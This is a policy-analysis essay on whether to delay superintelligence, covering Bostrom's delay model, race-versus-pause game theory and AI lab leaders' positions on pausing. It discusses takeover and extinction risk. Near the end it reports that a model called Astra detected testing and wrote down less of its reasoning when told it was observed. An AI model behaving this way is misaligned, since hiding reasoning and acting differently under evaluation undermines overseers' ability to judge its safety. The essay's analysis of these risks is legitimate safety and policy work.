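About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch, delaying it by a year would lead to up to 62 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore save more people now alive than it would lose if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. In the illustration with a 30 per cent starting risk, the first year of delay lowers it by more than five points.

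Bostrom's model also seems to exaggerate how many people would die during a short wait. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, while in the model 2.5 per cent die each year. The model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, but most people are young enough to be unlikely to die in the next decade or two. With the actual death rate (m = 0.008), the simplified rule gives a wait of about ten years instead of five. The right wait is probably a little shorter than ten years, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

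A LessWrong commenter who supports faster development argued that officials who hold up medical progress harm the people it would have saved, much as someone would by stopping a surgeon at gunpoint. Another commenter thought this confused causing a harm with withholding a benefit. The difference in risk matters more than that distinction, because the surgeon endangers only one patient, whereas a failed AI launch could kill everyone. The first commenter acknowledged that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

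Other medical progress would lower the risk of dying during the wait. Bostrom's example is a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with no greater risk of dying first than they now face in less than ten. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his conclusion. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far. A smaller advance would matter less. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the simplified rule would give a wait of eight years instead of five.

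Delaying AI also doesn't always delay cures by the same amount. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If trials and hospitals are the bottleneck, patients may get a treatment at almost the same time even if the AI that designed it arrives a few months later.

### How much safety extra time brings

Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. For a 30 per cent starting risk, the simplified rule gives very different answers for different rates of progress:

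| r (yearly fall in risk) | Wait if only the living count | Wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (1%) | Launch now | 341 years |
| 0.05 (5%) | Launch now | 100 years |
| 0.2 (18%) | 5 years | 32 years |
| 1 (63%) | 2.5 years | 8 years |

Slow progress is therefore a reason to hurry on one view and to be very patient on the other. If there were no progress, the rule would favour launching immediately on both views, because it gives no value to the years before the launch. The rule is least believable in this case, since at the assumed extinction rate humanity could expect about 10,000 more years without superintelligence, and those years are surely worth something. In Bostrom's own model, people who value the near future more than the distant future should never launch if the risk is 50 per cent and waiting does not reduce it.

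Estimates of the real rate are little more than informed guesses. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If two years halved it, r would be about 0.35. With a starting risk of 30 per cent, the simplified rule would then recommend waiting about four years even if it counted only people alive today, so on these numbers a year or two would be too short.

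Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20 per cent if Anthropic led by three months. He thinks it would be substantially lower if the company led by two or three years and spent the time well on safety. He gives no figure for the longer lead, but at an r of 0.2, three years would reduce a 20 per cent risk to 11 per cent.

Greenblatt also warns that once AI automates AI research, progress could become so fast that a developer would gain little time even by using only a fifth or a tenth of its computing power. Three months at that stage might bring several years' worth of advances. A developer that wanted people to have time to study each system would have to control both how much the systems improved and how many months passed between studies.

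### Ways a halt could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and many of them don't involve a rival. A pause that comes too early might make people less willing to stop when it would help. If people warn of a catastrophe and none happens, others may ignore the next warning. Regulators could also add paperwork without reducing the danger. These are good reasons to time a pause and write its rules carefully, but they would apply to almost any safety measure.

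A more specific worry is that the first models trained after a halt could be far more capable than the last ones before it, if chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. For example, if the available computing power doubled every year, a developer could use eight times as much after a three-year halt. People would also have missed the chance to learn from the models in between.

One commenter replied that a proper pause would also stop work on chips and methods. That would be much harder to enforce, and it would be unnecessary for a single decision-maker, who could use the stored-up computing power gradually, doubling the amount each year as if there had been no halt, and study each model along the way. The jump is dangerous mainly when the people in charge can't control what happens once the halt ends. In Bostrom's extreme case, for example, a ban lasts until an ordinary home computer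 could run a superintelligence, and nobody would be able to govern its use.

Enforcing a long halt could itself be dangerous. Somebody would need the power to find and stop forbidden work everywhere, and Bostrom fears that such an authority could become totalitarian. The same commenter pointed out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world dictatorship, and argued that large data centres are currently no harder to control. That would change if better training methods reduced the number of chips needed, because inspectors would have to watch far more people. A short halt needs much less enforcement power than one lasting decades.

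A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom compares the decision-maker with a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety research. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, so the danger is greatest when one authority controls the timing. If only people now alive matter, a permanent ban would deprive them of the whole gain from superintelligence. It would also be a serious loss on the impersonal view, because humanity would remain exposed to other threats indefinitely.

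One remedy is to decide in advance what would end the halt. The simplified rule does this by having the decision-maker launch when the risk falls to a certain level. The remaining wait gets shorter as research succeeds, so following the rule does not mean waiting "another five years" forever. But somebody has to measure the risk, and a cautious authority could always ask for one more test.

Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Bostrom mentions a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period, even if it made the next few years more dangerous. AI already in use might add to the danger by helping people make biological weapons. This is a good argument against waiting if a more advanced AI would provide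 protection, but a weaker one against the delay needed to make that AI safe enough to use.

### AI as a normal technology

Some people doubt that AI needs to be slowed down deliberately, because they expect the difficulty of using it in real conditions to slow it anyway. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this idea, which comes from Arvind Narayanan's work on AI as a "normal technology", in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car or a program that books travel has to make mistakes in real conditions before its makers can correct them. This experience takes time to build up, and many customers don't want to be the ones who provide it.

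This argument is convincing for products that work among people, and it would give governments time to respond to many of AI's effects. It applies less well to AI that helps with AI research, since developers can test a new training method on their own computers without waiting for customers. Public caution about new products did not hold back the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Narayanan's view also implies that people lose less by waiting for AI, because it will change medicine only gradually. Suppose that a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. At a starting risk of 30 per cent, Bostrom's full formula then gives a wait of about ten years, twice as long as when life expectancy after launch was 1,400 years. But people who see AI as a normal technology usually think the risk is much smaller as well. If it starts at 3 per cent, launching immediately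 is best under the same formula.

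## Whether removing the rival changes the conclusion

A country with a rival has to weigh the risk of going ahead against what it would lose by waiting, and also consider which of them will develop the technology first. Working through the same decision with and without the rival shows when the rival changes the conclusion.

### The same decision, worked twice

The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier calculations, a country values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. The country has an 80 per cent chance of being first if it races and a 50 per cent chance if it slows down alone. Slowing down reduces the value of any success by 3 per cent, because the benefits come later.

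In the middle case, racing carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster, so it is worth

0.70 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63

Slowing down alone reduces the risk only to 25 per cent. The rival may still finish first with a hurried system, and a country with a rival close behind cannot wait for long. Slowing down alone is therefore worth

0.75 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.97 = 0.55

With no rival, the country can't come second, and slowing down can reduce the risk to 10 per cent. Going fast is then worth 0.70 and slowing down is worth 0.87 (0.90 × 0.97). The table also includes a case with low risk and one with very high risk.

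| Risk if racing / slowing alone / slowing with no rival | Race | Slow down alone | No rival, fast | No rival, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2% / 1% / 1%) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Middle (30% / 25% / 10%) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| High (95% / 90% / 70%) | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Removing the rival reverses the decision only in the middle case. At low risk the country should go fast with or without the rival, because one percentage point of extra safety isn't worth a 3 per cent delay. At high risk it should slow down either way, though slowing down achieves far less while the rival carries on.

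In the middle case, the country without a rival gets more safety from slowing down and no longer risks coming second. The second change is enough to reverse the decision. With no rival, slowing down would be worth 0.73 even if it reduced the risk only to 25 per cent, compared with 0.70 for going fast. With the rival present, slowing down alone would have to cut the risk from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent to be as good as racing.

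People who mind a rival's victory less can reach a different conclusion even with the rival still competing. In the middle case, slowing down alone becomes the better choice when the rival's success is valued above about 0.88. At 0.9, it wins narrowly, by 0.691 to 0.686. In the other two cases, no value between 0 and 1 changes the decision. With these numbers, two people who agree about the danger may disagree about slowing down because of what they think of China, but only if the danger is moderate.

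### When the rival slows down too

Nobody can remove China as a rival, but it might agree to slow down. Suppose both countries slow down, the leader keeps its 80 per cent chance of being first, and the risk falls as far as it would with no rival. In the middle case, this is worth 0.79 to the leader, compared with 0.63 from a race. It is also better than racing after the rival has slowed down, which would be worth 0.70 even if it made victory certain.

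At low risk, slowing down together is worth 0.86, slightly less than the 0.88 from racing. At high risk, slowing down together is worth 0.26, far more than the country could get by racing. With these numbers, a country should slow down alongside its rival in the same cases where it should slow down if it had no rival.

A practical test for anyone who gives China as the reason for not slowing down is whether they would slow down if China did. Someone who says no must have another reason, which may or may not be a good one.

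### How much of the danger comes from haste

The table assumes that a country without a rival would be as hasty as a racing one unless it deliberately slowed down. This may be wrong. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he was sure researchers could solve the technical problem if they had time, focus and the best minds working together, but that it would be much harder if separate projects were racing each other.

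If Hassabis is right, ending the race would make AI safer even if nobody slowed down. Suppose a country without a rival took more care at its ordinary pace, reducing the risk from 30 per cent to 12. Going at that pace would be worth 0.88, while slowing down to bring the risk to 10 per cent would be worth 0.87, so slowing down would no longer be worthwhile. Ending the race therefore removes one reason for slowing down as well as the main objection to it.

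How much removing the rival matters depends on how much of the risk comes from the race. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the ordinary pace might still carry a 25 per cent risk. That pace would then be worth only 0.75, and slowing down would be clearly better.

American companies would also still compete with one another. Amodei said at Davos that if America stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". He may have been too confident, since a lawsuit followed in September and Anthropic and Google have other American competitors.

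### When a halt serves each country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues' race-or-pause model, published in May 2026, shows more exactly when two countries would both choose to halt out of self-interest. Each country's best choice depends on four quantities.

The gap in capability sets each side's chance of winning when both go at the same pace. W is the winner's advantage. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W is 1. In a disaster, both sides lose C, which can be more than 1. σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less racing improves a state's chance of winning.

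A state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where s is the chance that its own system would be safe and t the chance that the rival's would be. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for one that pauses.

Comparing the payoffs from racing and pausing shows how bad a disaster must be before a state should pause. Let q be its chance of losing when both sides go at the same pace, and let B be 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

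C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

These formulas give the following results. The first row is the case described earlier, and each of the others changes one assumption:

| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even match, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
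| Even match, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Even match, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Leader 90% likely to win, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues call the left-hand column Preemption and the right-hand one Safe Harmony. For evenly matched states, the middle column is Trust, in which each side will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. Diplomacy and inspections could determine which they do. In the last row, the middle column is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. A leader this far ahead would pause by itself once C reached 1.0, but the laggard would keep racing until C reached 3.7, so the laggard is the one that needs persuading.

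These thresholds are hard to meet. Someone who values a rival's victory at 0.5, halfway between success and disaster, has a C of 1 when W is 1. In the first row, that person should race even if the rival pauses. The worked example was more favourable to a joint slow-down because it started from a 30 per cent risk, while racing in this model carries a risk of only 15 per cent and greatly improves an evenly matched state's chance of winning.

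Without the rival, the chance of losing is zero and both thresholds fall to −1. The remaining state should then pause however mild the disaster would be, because the model includes no downside to delay. The model can therefore show how a rival prevents a pause, but not whether a pause would be worthwhile without a rival.

The model also leaves out the option Amodei prefers, continuing more slowly and carefully. Roussel and colleagues expect this option to be rational only in very specific circumstances, but they have not worked it out.

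Governments act on how bad they think a disaster would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived severity of an AI disaster is growing. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that year calling the risk of extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley declaration. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

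This is fairly weak evidence that a halt is getting closer. A single poll doesn't show a trend, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order and called the danger a hoax. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* cites more recent polling in which two thirds of Americans said AI is moving too fast, but people can think that without believing a disaster would be several times worse than a Chinese victory. There is also little evidence here about what Chinese leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues note that shortly after the *Statement on Superintelligence*, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which is a sign against a halt.

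The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised that statement. Both facts are reasons to be careful with the more hopeful reading of the evidence, though neither makes the algebra wrong.

### Who would slow down if the others did

In 2026, campaigners turned the test into a demand. According to SFist (2026), a group called Stop the AI Race planned rallies in March outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asking every chief executive to promise publicly to pause if every other laboratory did the same. By July the group had tightened the wording. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined that month's march because he admired how simple the demand was, quotes it in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) as requiring every other major laboratory "in the world" to pause "credibly". Trazzi, one of the organisers, specified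 that this included China.

At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* report this answer. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

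In July he suggested a smaller agreement, under which an American standards body would receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found serious risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reports. This would not require the whole world to agree first, though it would do less than a worldwide pause.

Amodei also wanted more time. At Davos, he said he preferred Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years to his own of one or two. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, said that he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. His answer implies that removing the rival would change his conclusion, since he would slow down if China did too.

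Anthropic made a similar proposal in June, when it said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses that the proposal depends on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification. Anthropic set this condition because it thought one laboratory would achieve much less by stopping alone.

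Altman's position has moved in the same direction. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that in September he accepted that giving more weight to safety would involve a tradeoff and said it would be worth it.

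The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are harder to classify. They asked for the tools to slow down, which they could do while hoping never to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". But Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, thought that coordinating to slow down was necessary for survival. These two reports suggest that signatories would disagree about whether to use those tools.

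### Who would slow down regardless

Some reasons for slowing down would hold even if a lab had no competitors. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But his remedy, capability limits for the industry, depends on what competitors do.

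Even people who expect a disaster rarely ask one country to stop alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote a draft treaty in 2025. It proposes a halt led jointly by the United States and China, with verification because the two sides don't trust each other. The reason may be that, in the high-risk row of the table, stopping alone is slightly better than racing but leaves most of the danger in place.

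Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training at the DealBook conference in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, another speaker, replied that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection doesn't depend on China either, because a government without foreign rivals would still have to watch its own developers to enforce a ban.

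The clearest cases of a company slowing down without a matching promise from its rivals are the weeks-long delays at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody knows whether either company would accept a delay of a year.

### Who would not slow down in any case

Trump often mentions China, but he doesn't believe in the danger, so he belongs in the low-risk row, where removing the rival doesn't change the conclusion.

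Mark Zuckerberg's objection is about freedom. In July he told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A Chinese promise to slow down wouldn't address that objection. But he was talking about control of the technology, and someone could dislike tight controls and still accept a slower pace.

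The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. This is the usual race objection, and we can't tell from it what he would want if China did wait. Many others who mention China have likewise explained why they oppose slowing down alone, but haven't been asked about slowing down together.

### Amodei's reasons against stopping

In his November essay, Amodei says stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason concerns a rival, so he would presumably still oppose abandoning AI if China gave it up.

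The other two reasons are much stronger against a permanent halt than against a temporary one. A pause would only delay the benefits, not give them up. The belief that safe AI is possible can even support a pause, because waiting for safety research makes little sense unless the research can succeed. Amodei's argument against stopping for a year or two therefore depends mostly on the fear of authoritarian states.

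This fits his proposal. He rejects stopping but is convinced that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". So by his account, removing the rival would allow a much longer slow-down but wouldn't lead him to support a ban.

He adds in brackets that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This sounds like a promise to stop alone, whatever competitors did. It is vaguer than the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe rather than on whether its safeguards are ready. Those leaders could remain hopeful for a long time while their models grew more dangerous.

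### Three doctrines about the future of AI

These answers rest on different expectations about what the technology will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert views into three groups.

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. AI would speed up AI research, so a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The leader could then develop weapons that neutralised its opponents' defences at little cost, and could forcibly stop all other AI programmes. The doctrine assumes the builder can control the system.

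Supporters of the extinction doctrine reject that assumption. They largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but think researchers are not on course to learn how to control a superintelligence in time. They expect humanity to die out or lose power permanently, either in a sudden takeover or by gradually handing over its economy and politics to machines.

Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving one country command of the world or ending civilisation. Some are optimistic, while others fear mass unemployment, manipulation and concentrated wealth.

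Whether removing the rival changes the conclusion depends on the doctrine. Supporters of the extinction doctrine should want to slow down with or without a rival, though they have much more to gain if the rival slows down too. On the replacement doctrine, technical risk is low and coming second is less serious, so there is little reason either to race a rival or to wait. Supporters of the dominance doctrine have the strongest reason to race. If the rival verifiably slowed down, their decision would depend on how sure they were that they could control the system.

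Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between the doctrines, and Amodei does so openly. They quote him on turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", which is the language of dominance, but he also fears losing control. They also quote Hendrycks's 2025 strategy paper, which says that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. In 2026 he was calling for a pause. People who take both dangers seriously are the most likely to be in the middle row, where a rival's presence changes the answer.

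### How far to trust the answers

New Savanna quotes a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who wanted Hassabis's pause to happen but noted that agreeing to it was "a pretty easy thing to say". Nobody expected all the other companies to stop soon, so Hassabis was unlikely to have to keep his word.

Promises of this kind also have a logical weakness. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each promise to pause if the other two do. All three can keep their promises without ever pausing, because each is waiting for the others. The promises would still be useful, since none of the three could claim that its competitors would refuse. But someone has to set a date and check that all three stop on it.

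In the middle row of the table, a company that honestly wanted a joint slow-down would still be right to refuse to slow down alone. Refusing is therefore not enough to show the bad faith that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, saw in the July letter. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web. His complaint has more force against someone who says that disaster is nearly certain and keeps building, because in the high-risk row slowing down alone is the better choice.

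The companies' conduct so far offers a partial test. Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, credits OpenAI with an expensive decision when it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. But outside testers then found that the model, Astra, detected about half the time that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

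OpenAI's own rules also weaken its answer. Rodriguez points out that since 2025 they have allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. This gives OpenAI an excuse to be less careful when its competitors are. The rules don't commit it to anything if competitors become more careful.

Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity, because the company announced it without waiting for anyone else. The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, after falling the week before. Many things affect one day's trading, but investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting. If they would also tolerate a longer delay, competition is a weaker excuse than the companies have claimed.

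A company could make its answer more believable by stating in advance what evidence of its rivals' restraint it would accept and who would judge that evidence. Hassabis stated neither at Davos, but the standards body he proposed in July could at least judge the evidence for American companies.
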